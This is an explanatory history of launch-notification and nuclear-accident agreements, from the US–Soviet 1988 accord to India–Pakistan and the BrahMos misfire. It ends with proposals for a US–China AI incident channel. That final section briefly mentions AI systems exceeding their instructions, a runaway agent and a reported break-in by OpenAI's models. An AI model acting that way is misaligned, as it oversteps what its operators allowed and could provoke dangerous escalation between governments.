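Under a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, each government had to warn ships and aircraft before doing anything hazardous on the high seas, such as landing a missile there. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*, these warnings temporarily closed an area but did not have to mention a missile. The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have required notice before an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) left national territory, or before several were launched together. The treaty's notice rules did not cover missiles launched from submarines, and the United States never ratified it.

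In 1982 President Reagan proposed notice of every ICBM and submarine missile launch, whatever its direction. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a history of launch notices by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), Soviet negotiators would not consider such measures outside a full arms treaty. The proposal therefore went into the draft of START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, and stayed there for years.

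By May 1988 the two sides had very similar wording on launch notices but still had no treaty. According to a White House statement published by the Reagan Library (1988), the United States suggested in the middle of that month that they make a separate agreement on launch notices. They signed it in Moscow on 31 May. As in 1970 and 1971, a harder negotiation had delayed an uncontroversial measure, which took only about two weeks to complete once the two were separated.

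### What a 1988 notice must contain

Each government must give at least 24 hours' notice of any launch of an ICBM or a submarine-launched ballistic missile. It sends the notice through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres. The notice must give:

- the planned date of the launch;
- the launch area, which for a submarine can be as vague as a quarter of an ocean or a named sea;
- the coordinates of the area where the re-entry vehicles will land.

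The notice is valid for four days from the planned date. The government does not have to send a correction if it delays the launch within those four days or cancels it.

Under the 1988 agreement, officials no longer had to decide whether a long-range missile was heading "in the direction of" the other country, and even a test flight entirely over Siberia required notice. Shorter-range missiles still come under Article 4 of the 1971 agreement, since the 1988 text leaves earlier obligations unchanged.

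The terms also made compliance easy by requiring little disclosure. A submarine depends on concealment, and naming a quarter of an ocean reveals almost nothing about its position. The notice need not state the type of missile, the hour of launch or the number of warheads. The launching government also decides how large to make the impact area. It could in theory declare half the Pacific, but such a vague notice would not reassure anyone tracking the missile.

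START, signed in 1991, also required each government to announce launches that used one of these missiles to put an object into space, and to specify the radio frequencies on which a test missile would broadcast its flight data. The rules on flight data lapsed in December 2009, while the 1988 agreement has no end date.

### The 2000 memorandum and the Hague Code

Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in 1998 to share data from their countries' missile warning systems, partly in response to the 1995 alarm over a Norwegian research rocket. In June 2000 the two governments agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow. The *Russia-United States Memorandum of Agreement on Establishment of a Joint Center* (American Presidency Project, 2000) lists preventing a missile launch caused by a false warning as one of its aims. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians were to staff the centre around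 the clock and compare what each country's satellites and radars had detected, including some launches by other countries.

A second memorandum, signed that December, set out the launch notices that would accompany the centre. It extended the duty to notify to cover space launches and much shorter-range ballistic missiles, down to about 500 kilometres. Each government would give between 24 hours' and 30 days' notice of a four-day launch window, then confirm the launch within 48 hours. Each would also warn the other before bringing down a satellite or running an experiment in space that might disrupt warning systems.

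Neither the centre nor the memorandum came into operation. Alberque and colleagues report that talks stalled in 2001, when the new Bush administration prioritised missile defence, and that the two sides argued over funding, tax and legal liability. Russia then refused to carry out the memorandum while the US continued missile defence work with NATO in Europe. The Obama administration tried again, but the effort ended after Russia violated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

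The Hague Code of Conduct, adopted in 2002, is a voluntary code on ballistic missiles intended for all countries. It has 145 subscribing countries, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). Subscribers promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, giving the general class of vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. The code sets no deadline for these notices and does not firmly define which missiles it covers.

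Even the two countries with the most practice complied poorly. The United States withheld its notices at first because it was waiting for the 2000 memorandum to take effect. Russia began sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was not complying. In 2010 the United States agreed to announce most of its launches, partly to get Russia to start again, The Moscow Times reported in *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. Subscribers keep the notices confidential, so outsiders can't tell how well either country has complied since then.

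### Russia and China agree on directions, 2009

China has not joined the Hague Code, but it signed a launch notice agreement with Russia in October 2009. Russia had a particular reason to want one, because China fires most of its ICBM tests north or north-east, towards Russian territory.

The negotiators kept the idea of direction from Article 4 but defined it by compass points. China must announce ballistic missiles with ranges above 2,000 kilometres if it launches them towards the west, north-west, north or north-east. Russia must do the same for launches towards the east, north-east, south or south-east. The agreement also covers space launches. Each government gives at least 24 hours' notice of a launch and confirms it within 48 hours.

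Unusually, each government may launch one missile without advance notice in the first five years and two a year after that. This exception probably made the agreement easier for both militaries to accept, but it also makes an unannounced launch harder to interpret, since it could be a breach, a permitted exception or an attack.

In 2020 Russia and China extended the agreement until December 2030. Alberque and colleagues think the launch directions it specifies are becoming outdated, because in 2021 China tested a weapon that travels partly in orbit and could hit Russia even if China launched it in the opposite direction.

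### Russia's notices after it suspended New START

In February 2023 Russia suspended New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but promised to keep announcing missile launches under the 1988 agreement. On 29 March Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, seemed to reverse this by saying that Moscow had halted all exchanges under New START, including warnings of missile tests. The next day he clarified that the 1988 notices would continue, according to Vladimir Isachenkov's Associated Press story *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (ClickOrlando, 2023). Ryabkov would not say whether the 1988 agreement covered every test that Russia had to announce under New START.

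In June the United States stopped giving Russia data on the status and location of US missiles. Ryabkov then repeated the promise, and China Daily quoted him as saying that Washington also intended to keep to the 1988 agreement.

Russia also notified Washington before it fired an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. Analysts generally class the Oreshnik as an intermediate-range missile, so the 1988 agreement probably did not require notice. But American satellites would see a large missile that could carry nuclear warheads, so Moscow had good reason to make sure Washington did not misread it.

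New START expired in February 2026, but the State Department confirmed in April 2025 that the 1988 agreement remains in force independently of it. In August 2026, nonproliferation.eu reported that both countries were fulfilling the agreement. Because most compliance information is confidential, Alberque and colleagues inferred the same from the lack of accusations. This evidence is indirect but fairly strong, because each government could see for itself if a notice was missing, and since 2022 each has had plenty of reason to embarrass the other.

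### China's Pacific tests of 2024 and 2026

On 25 September 2024 China fired an ICBM more than 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, its first such test over that ocean since 1980. No agreement required China to give advance notice, but it notified the United States and, reportedly, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. Alberque and colleagues think China was probably more open than usual because such a test was so rare and because it feared an angry reaction in the region. They saw the notice as a hopeful sign that China might eventually negotiate a formal agreement.

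In the next test, on 6 July 2026, a Chinese nuclear-powered submarine fired a ballistic missile into the Pacific. Taiwanese sources said it landed about 300 kilometres east of Tonga. A State Department official complained that China had given only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). An American representative in Geneva later said that China had not notified every country concerned and had given those it did notify at most two hours' notice.

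On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called on all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile and space launches. The notice should include the same details as one given under the Hague Code, according to Mission Norway's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that China had given notice out of goodwill and was not bound by the code because it had never joined, according to CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026).

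Li was right about the code. It sets no deadline, so even a subscriber could give two hours' notice without breaking its terms. His claim that China had conducted only three ICBM tests to date was less convincing. That number is correct only if he was counting flights into the Pacific and leaving out the tests that China fires towards Russia.

The American complaint also had some practical merit, because two hours' notice leaves little time to ask about missing details. Two hours may still be enough to keep a warning centre from mistaking a test for an attack, if the message reaches the officers on duty.

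Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 but reached only modest agreements, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three countries are due to hold further discussions, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). A launch notice agreement between the United States and China would be an obvious subject for those discussions, since it would not limit either country's weapons.

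### Why governments keep this promise

A government plans a test launch well in advance, so the officials who send the notice know what will happen. They don't have to work out the cause of an accident, decide whether it could lead to war, or admit a mistake. Long-range tests are also infrequent enough that announcing each one takes little work.

A missing or false notice is easy to discover. Suppose Russia fires a missile from a submarine in the Barents Sea towards its test range in Kamchatka, in the country's far east. American satellites detect the heat of the engines, which shows where and when the missile was launched. As satellites and radars follow its flight, computers estimate where it will land. Officers checking this data against Russia's notice would see within minutes if the notice was missing, gave the wrong date or launch area, or declared a different impact area. The United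 States could then ask Russia for an explanation over the hotline and use its own data to support any complaint.

This check has limits. A government may cancel an announced launch without telling anyone, so it breaks no rule if the launch never happens. Satellites also cannot detect whether a missile carries a live warhead. A notice therefore cannot rule out an attack disguised as a test, at least until the missile's course is clear.

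A government gains little by staying silent about a launch, because the other side will see the missile anyway and may take it for an attack. The notice reveals only the date and the launch and impact areas, which satellites would soon show more precisely. By contrast, satellites could not recognise a test of an AI model by its heat.

Visibility cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia stopped sending notices under the Hague Code for a time, even though satellites can see the launches it covers just as well. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries, including one between India and Pakistan, last longer than ambitious ones when they address a real security concern. The 1988 agreement required a short message about the missiles that each side feared most. The 2000 memorandum covered far more, and Russia made implementing it depend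 on the dispute over missile defence.

China may also have more to lose from giving notice than Russia or the United States does. With notice, American ships and aircraft would know when and where to collect data on a Chinese missile, and China relies on secrecy and mobile launchers to protect its much smaller arsenal. It would also get less in return, because American tests over the Pacific do not threaten Chinese territory. But secrecy is probably not the only obstacle, since China has promised Russia at least 24 hours' notice of most long-range missiles that fly in Russia's direction.

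## Similar agreements by France, Britain, India and Pakistan, 1976 to the present

The 1971 agreement covered only the United States and the Soviet Union, so it did not require France or Britain to notify the Soviet Union if one of their warheads exploded by accident. Both countries later made their own agreements with the Soviet Union, and India and Pakistan made one with each other in 2007.

### France and Britain

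France and the Soviet Union made their agreement on 16 July 1976 through an exchange of letters between their foreign ministers, Jean Sauvagnargues and Andrei Gromyko. The letters, printed in the UN Security Council's *Official Records, Thirty-First Year, Supplement for July, August and September 1976* (1977), contain five short points. They repeat, almost word for word, the 1971 promise to maintain safeguards, including the phrase "as it deems necessary". They also keep the optional exchange of information about unexplained nuclear incidents and make the direct line between the Elysée Palace and the Kremlin the main channel for urgent messages.

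The letters omit the duties to report unexplained warnings, to announce missile launches, and to destroy a weapon or make it harmless. France had no missile warning network comparable to the American or Soviet ones, so a duty to report strange radar tracks would have fallen mainly on the Soviet Union.

The French letters also set a different test for reporting an accident. The 1971 agreement covered incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war. The letters cover incidents that could set off one of the two countries' own weapons and "could be construed as likely to have harmful effects on the other Party". Officials may find this test easier to apply, since they can judge where fallout might drift more readily than whether a war might start. But the letters don't require either country to report incidents involving anyone else's weapons.

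In the letters, France and the Soviet Union based the agreement on their "special responsibilities" as nuclear powers. Status was probably part of the attraction. France had left NATO's military command in 1966 and insisted that its nuclear force was independent, so it would not have wanted Washington to handle its accidents. Moscow also had a practical interest, because France and Britain were among the third countries whose weapons might start the kind of war that Soviet negotiators had worried about in 1970.

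In Britain some of the pressure came from Parliament. In July 1976 the Labour MP Frank Allaun asked whether Britain would propose a similar agreement, and a minister replied that the government would first study the French one, according to Hansard (1976), the official record of debates. Allaun kept asking, and in March 1977 the defence secretary, Fred Mulley, told him that such a treaty needed "the fullest consideration by all those concerned" (Hansard, *Nuclear Weapons East West Agreement*). Those concerned probably included the United States and NATO, since Britain's submarines carried American-made missiles and were assigned to the alliance.

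Britain and the Soviet Union signed their Agreement on the Prevention of Accidental Nuclear War on 10 October 1977. Arms control specialists generally consider it closely related to the French and American agreements. The two countries had been connected by a hotline since 1967. John Stanley, a defence minister, told Parliament that Britain could use it after any event open to misinterpretation, and that the 1977 agreement "further clarified" these arrangements (Hansard, 1984). When the two governments improved the hotline in 1987, they cited their obligations under Article I of the agreement (FCDO, *Improvement of the Direct Communications Link*, 1987).

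Another defence minister, Peter Blaker, assured MPs that the arrangements were very effective and "regularly tested" (Hansard, 1982). He presumably meant that the communications were tested, because there is no public record of a real accident notice under either agreement. In the same exchange, an MP said that the Soviet press agency Novosti had threatened instant retaliation if one of NATO's planned new missiles were fired at the Soviet Union by accident. Blaker disputed Novosti's six-minute figure for the missile's flight time but did not explain how a hotline message could help if Moscow really intended to retaliate at once.

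### From Lahore to the 2007 agreement

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. They share a long border, and a defence analyst quoted by SpaceWar said missiles would take three to four minutes to fly between them.

The prime ministers of India and Pakistan met in Lahore in February 1999 and promised immediate steps to reduce the risk of accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. A memorandum signed at the same meeting committed each government to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could cause harmful fallout or a nuclear war between them. It also committed them to conclude an agreement on advance notice of ballistic missile tests.

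Within months of the Lahore memorandum, fighting broke out at Kargil in Kashmir, and a military standoff followed in 2001 and 2002. The Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) attributes a long stalemate in the nuclear talks to these crises. The talks resumed in 2004. India gave Pakistan a draft accidents agreement in August 2005, and the two sides first discussed it the following April, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Pakistan, India reduce risk of ‘accidental’ nuclear war* (2006). They signed it in New Delhi on 21 February 2007, eight years to the day after the memorandum. Days earlier, attackers had firebombed a train that ran between the two countries. Both foreign ministers presented the decision to go ahead with the talks as a sign of cooperation, according to Arab News' *India, Pakistan Sign Nuclear Deal*.

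The signed text of the *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (India's Ministry of External Affairs) resembles the older agreements but covers radioactive fallout as well as war.

| Subject | US–Soviet, 1971 | French–Soviet, 1976 | Indian–Pakistani, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own safeguards | Maintain, and improve as each deems necessary | Almost the same | Almost the same |
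| Incidents to report | Accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incidents with a possible nuclear detonation and a risk of nuclear war | Accidental or unexplained incidents that could set off one of their weapons and seem likely to harm the other country | Nuclear weapon accidents that could cause fallout harmful to both sides or a nuclear war between them |
| Unexplained warnings | Report immediately | No duty | No duty |
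| Missile launches | Announce some in advance | No duty | Separate agreement of 2005 |
| Dealing with the weapon | Render it harmless or destroy it | No duty | Limit the radiological consequences |
| Main channel | Washington–Moscow hotline | Elysée–Kremlin line | Foreign secretaries' and military hotlines |
| Duration | Unlimited | No end date | Five years, renewable if both agree |

The Lahore memorandum covered unauthorised and unexplained incidents, but the 2007 notification duty mentions only accidents. This is a loss because a government could now wait to give notice until it knows that an explosion was an accident.

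A further sentence limits the duty to accidents that might spread significant radiation across borders or "have security implication for the other Party". The second condition is quite broad, but the agreement covers only accidents involving nuclear weapons, not those at civilian reactors. In 2012 Pakistan proposed a separate arrangement for early notice of nuclear emergencies, but India preferred to rely on existing international conventions, according to the Stimson Center.

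The 2007 agreement also adds a rule that neither government may pass on what it learns to a third country without the other's consent, except where the environment, public health or safety is concerned. This might make it easier to admit an accident, since the embarrassment would stay largely between the two governments.

### Notice of ballistic missile tests

The two governments had finished the missile test agreement first, on 3 October 2005. It covers surface-to-surface ballistic missiles launched from land or sea. According to the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, each government must:

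- give at least three days' notice of a five-day period in which it plans to launch;
- keep the launch site at least 40 kilometres from the border and from the Line of Control, the ceasefire line in Kashmir;
- keep the planned impact area at least 75 kilometres away from both;
- plan a path that crosses neither line and stays at least 40 kilometres from them.

The notice is very short. It gives the dates and confirms that the site, path and impact area follow the rules, without saying where they are. The 1988 US–Soviet agreement requires coordinates for the impact area but does not restrict where a government may aim. In South Asia, much of the reassurance comes from the distance rules, because a test missile that obeys them should never look as if it is heading for the other country. India and Pakistan must also publish the usual warnings to aircraft and ships.

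The Stimson Center finds that India and Pakistan usually give notice of missile tests, with some gaps. Neither country has consistently announced tests of its shortest-range missiles, and India did not announce a submarine missile test in 2016. India might have argued that a missile fired from under water is not "surface-to-surface", but the omission caused resentment in Pakistan.

Before the agreement, India and Pakistan could use missile tests to make threats. During the standoff of 2001 and 2002, Pakistan tested three types of missile in quick succession, which alarmed India and led Western diplomats to intervene urgently. The two governments avoided such tests after the Mumbai attacks of 2008 and during the crisis of 2019, though the Stimson Center is rightly cautious about crediting the agreement for this restraint. Pakistan tested a ballistic missile again in early May 2025, days before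 fighting began.

### Renewals and the fighting of May 2025

India and Pakistan must both agree each time to extend the 2007 agreement, as they did in February 2012. In 2017 Pakistan proposed a second extension and India accepted it in a diplomatic note, Dawn reported. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) gives the new term as 2017 to 2022. Neither government appears to have announced a third extension. The Stimson Center still counted the agreement among the existing measures in 2024, so the two governments may have renewed it without announcing it. If they did not, it has expired.

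The missile test agreement is more durable, because it continues for another five years unless one or both governments decide otherwise (text in PA-X, a database of peace agreements). Even so, senior officials agreed to extend it in December 2011, according to Dawn's *Pakistan and India agree to extend nuclear pacts* (2011). If neither side objected, its latest term began in October 2025.

After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April 2025, Pakistan threatened to suspend all its bilateral agreements with India. In May the two countries exchanged air, missile and drone strikes for four days, stopping after their directors general of military operations spoke on their hotline. Neither government appears to have given the six months' notice needed to withdraw from either nuclear agreement, so the missile test agreement is probably still in force. The status of the accidents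 agreement is doubtful. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the two governments still send each other test notices, because they must keep the notices confidential.

### The BrahMos accident of 9 March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. A cruise missile flies through the atmosphere under power and can turn, whereas a ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts. The BrahMos came from the Sirsa area in northern India and crashed near the Pakistani city of Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody.

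The incident lasted from 6:43 to 6:50 p.m., according to Eurasia Review's *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*. Fakhar's *BrahMos misadventure* says the missile spent more than three minutes and 44 seconds in Pakistani airspace and travelled about 124 kilometres there. FAS's *Flying Under The Radar* notes that the missile does not appear to have had a self-destruct mechanism, so nobody could stop it once it was in the air.

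India did not use the foreign secretaries' hotline to notify Pakistan, as the Stimson Center points out, or the military hotline, according to the Pakistani think tank CASS. Pakistan's military announced the intrusion at a news conference on 10 March. India publicly admitted it the next day and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance (Kimball 2022, *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*).

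According to the United States Institute of Peace, reports later emerged that Pakistan had prepared a retaliatory strike but held back. Pakistan had good reasons to suspect an accident. The countries were not in a crisis, and Frank O'Donnell, a specialist on South Asian nuclear forces, notes in South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O'Donnell* that there were no Indian troop movements or intercepted military "chatter". Pakistan worked this out without help from India. During the 2019 crisis, it might have interpreted the same evidence quite differently.

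India could have called while Pakistani commanders were deciding what to do next, though probably not before the missile landed.

In August 2022 an Indian inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them (Kadidal, 2022). In 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that crew members had left the missile's combat connectors attached to a junction box. The Express Tribune's *Real motives behind BrahMos firing into Pakistan*, a hostile opinion piece, adds that the inquiry blamed human error, contrary to India's first explanation. Pakistan had already rejected the inquiry's findings and demanded a joint investigation, which it did not get.

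### Which agreements applied

The 2005 agreement, which Kimball mentions in connection with India's delay, did not apply because it covers planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an unplanned launch of a cruise missile. The Stimson Center argues that Pakistan would have been better prepared if the agreement had included cruise missiles. Including them might help when a test goes wrong, but India had not scheduled a test that evening and so would have had nothing to announce.

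The 2007 agreement probably did not apply either, because it covers only accidents "relating to nuclear weapons". An unnamed Pakistani official called the BrahMos nuclear-capable, while Scientific American reported that it was apparently not designed to carry nuclear weapons. Either way, this missile was unarmed. The last announced extension of the agreement had also expired less than three weeks earlier.

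A 1991 agreement on preventing airspace violations fits the accident best. It requires each side to investigate an inadvertent violation promptly and to tell the other's air force headquarters the results "without delay". CASS considers India's silence a breach. That reading is reasonable, but the negotiators were mainly thinking of aircraft, and the agreement requires each side to report the results of an investigation, which takes longer than reporting the event itself.

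The original 1971 terms would not have worked much better, because they would not have required India to report a launch that could not have caused a nuclear detonation. A rule like Article 3 might have required Pakistan to tell India about an unidentified object it had detected, which would at least have made it harder for India to stay silent that evening.

Defining a duty by weapon type is a problem because the launching government knows what it has fired, but the other government may not. Pakistani officers could track the missile's speed and path, but could not see whether it had a warhead. Conventional weapons may also have weaker safeguards. *BrahMos can't be mistaken for nuclear-tipped missile* (Shukla, 2022) notes that India required two people to launch a nuclear ballistic missile but not an air-launched BrahMos. The agreements therefore left out a weapon that was probably easier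 to fire by mistake than a nuclear missile. A duty to report AI incidents could have a similar gap if it covered only military systems, since the victim of a cyberattack may not know what kind of system is behind it.

A better duty might cover any weapon that crosses the border without orders, whatever it carries. *Accidental/Inadvertent Indian Missile Launch and Procedural Arms Control in South Asia* includes incident notification among five measures it tests against the BrahMos case. This broader duty would need a lower limit, or the two governments would have to report every stray shell and small drone in Kashmir.

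Even under an agreement with wider scope, India might not have called. It had two working hotlines and needed no treaty to use them. The crew must have known almost at once that the missile had launched, even if nobody yet knew why. Perhaps officials wanted an explanation before they admitted anything, but the one they gave after two days turned out to be wrong. Telling Pakistan within minutes that a missile had launched by accident, and that the cause was not yet known, would have been more useful and more accurate.

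India fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistani air bases in May 2025, so if another one crosses the border by mistake, Pakistan will have much less reason to assume it is an accident.

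## From proposals to a US–China AI incident channel, 2021 to December 2026

Human error caused the BrahMos launch, but some specialists were already worried that a weapon's own software might send it somewhere nobody intended. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "International Autonomous Incidents Agreement" in *AI and International Stability*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They modelled it on the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which set rules for how the two navies' ships and aircraft should behave near each other. They also suggested marking autonomous vehicles so that other forces could recognise them, keeping them out of some areas, and keeping nuclear launch decisions under strict human control.

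The naval precedent suits drones and robotic ships, which can keep their distance from each other, but it is less useful for an AI model running in a data centre. Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues considered such models in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop that OpenAI held with a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. Their six measures included crisis hotlines, shared incident reports, joint testing and published descriptions of what each model can do. Most of these need AI companies to cooperate, and such companies had no counterpart in the nuclear agreements. A year later Ruhl proposed adapting the 1971 agreement itself.

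American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and neither side announced any agreement. The two governments then went more than two years without another official conversation about AI, as Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

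In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the American wording quoted by Lonergan. This was probably easy to accept, since neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement does not cover the systems that inform the decision. Humans were in control during the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, and the danger came from false warnings produced by their computers. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by AsiaOne, considers the statement an important point of agreement but finds signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

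### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Official talks became possible again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there that the two countries would establish a protocol for AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He thought the United States could hold such talks because it was "in the lead".

By Karson and Koh's account, the protocol Bessent described was meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. At that stage he was not describing an accident hotline. Trump mentioned "guardrails", and China's Foreign Ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue. The first session did not take place until September.

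### Competing designs for a channel

Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, used the opening to propose a narrower arrangement, a dedicated line on which the two governments would voluntarily notify each other of urgent AI incidents. They object that the existing lines are too slow and that an official who answers a general-purpose hotline may not be able to judge how serious a stolen model or a runaway agent is. The governments also have no shared definitions or procedures for AI incidents, and China has left calls unanswered during political disputes.

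They would put civilian agencies in charge, since they expect military institutions to be more vulnerable to political quarrels. One possible arrangement is as follows:

- **In Washington**, the State Department would lead, because it already runs the American Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main point of contact with leading AI developers, would supply the technical knowledge.
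- **In Beijing**, the Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees safety assessments of models before release. The Cyberspace Administration could also lead, which would connect the channel more directly to technical staff.

Karson and Koh propose a three-tier framework for when officials would use the channel and how it would operate in each case. They draw on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which distinguishes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. They prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like something a regulator demands. They also suggest a standard message template adapted from existing frameworks, such as the OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents.

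Officials would also exchange routine messages so that they were familiar with the channel before an emergency. Regular missile launch notices support this idea, since they have kept the risk reduction centres staffed and practised even when US–Russian relations were very bad.

Karson and Koh would limit the channel to factual, technical information and exclude attribution and intelligence exchange. This limit would keep officials from using the channel to trade accusations, but it is hard to apply strictly. The most valuable message after a runaway cyberattack would probably be that nobody had ordered the attack, which is a statement about intentions and responsibility as much as a technical fact.

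They also worry that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier bilateral arrangements. They argue that neither government can easily use the channel as leverage if both expect to benefit about equally, and they see some evidence that both do. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of its Mythos model seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to AI risk, and China's 2025 emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

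Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, by contrast, wants a dedicated military hotline, because he mainly worries that automated cyber exchanges could escalate before people can intervene. In September 2026 he also proposed red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would give special protection to energy, finance and healthcare systems. He urged the two governments to define "meaningful human control" together, since otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of machine autonomy.

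Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed a related limit on cyberattacks. Her rule would not forbid AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command and communications or its strategically important infrastructure, but only humans could initiate them. It addresses the danger that an AI system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the victim could not tell whether the other government had ordered the attack.

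Sisson's rule would make a channel more necessary. If both governments had promised that a person would authorise every such attack, the victim of an accidental attack would have more reason to think it was deliberate, unless the other government quickly explained.

Neither the civilian nor the military design is clearly better. A military line would reach the officers who might retaliate, while civilian agencies are closer to the companies that would know what went wrong. The two governments could have both. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly kept the leaders' hotline for emergencies and used the risk reduction centres for routine notices.

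Xiao, the deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, suggested starting smaller. She thinks both countries have an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities know most about advanced AI while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. She would begin by having relevant agencies name emergency contact points, which could develop into a fuller mechanism later. This would be quick to arrange, but the agencies would still need to agree on when to use them.

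*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposed the broadest plan. It listed five aims for the September talks, the first of which was an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. The others included agreeing on what counts as a "genuine security threat" from AI and setting up a working group on slowing AI development if such a threat appeared. It recommended that the Americans open with a technical briefing on the July break-in by OpenAI's models and let the Chinese ask questions.

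China's state broadcaster used the phrase "genuine security threat" in a post that many observers took as a statement of Beijing's conditions. It asked Washington to separate such threats from mere technological competition and to show that any rules would also bind American companies. The Center for American Progress thought the second condition was easier to meet than it looked, because American states were already investigating OpenAI and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. It also suggested that Beijing probably fears an uncontrollable American model more than a Chinese one. If so, China has good reason to want to receive notices but less reason to expect that it will have to send them.

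The "red phone" is easier to achieve than the rest of this plan, and tying them together risks delaying it. In 1970 and 1971 the dispute over missile limits held up the accident measures, although nobody seriously opposed notification. If the channel depended on an agreement to slow AI development, the delay might be much longer.

### "AI incidents" and "SI incidents"

On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Bessent did not explain how the system would work. Lonergan quotes his general reason for it, that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency".

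China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trade talks are an odd place for a crisis channel, because China's Foreign Ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, while Bessent and He usually deal with tariffs and supply chains. One advantage is that senior officials meet often for the trade talks, but an AI channel attached to them could suffer whenever a trade dispute gets worse.

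The presidents approved the idea in Washington that week. The White House published its account late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording.

| Point | White House | China's Foreign Ministry |
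|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The two accounts agree on nearly everything except the name of the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. On 29 September he signed an executive order replacing "artificial intelligence" with the new term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The White House also announced that Xi had agreed to use it, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's Foreign Ministry, however, kept writing "AI" in its English text.

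This could cause confusion, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. By that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would exclude a malfunctioning drone and perhaps every incident so far. The executive order makes it fairly clear that Washington means AI in general, but the two governments would be wise to put that in writing before an official has to decide whether a failure qualifies.

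China's Foreign Ministry added that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. In *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, Wu (2026) quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw these working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The memorandum might eventually provide something like Jiang's hotline, though neither government has linked it to AI.

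### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the channel in a New York speech that the Treasury released on 11 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The two sides had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

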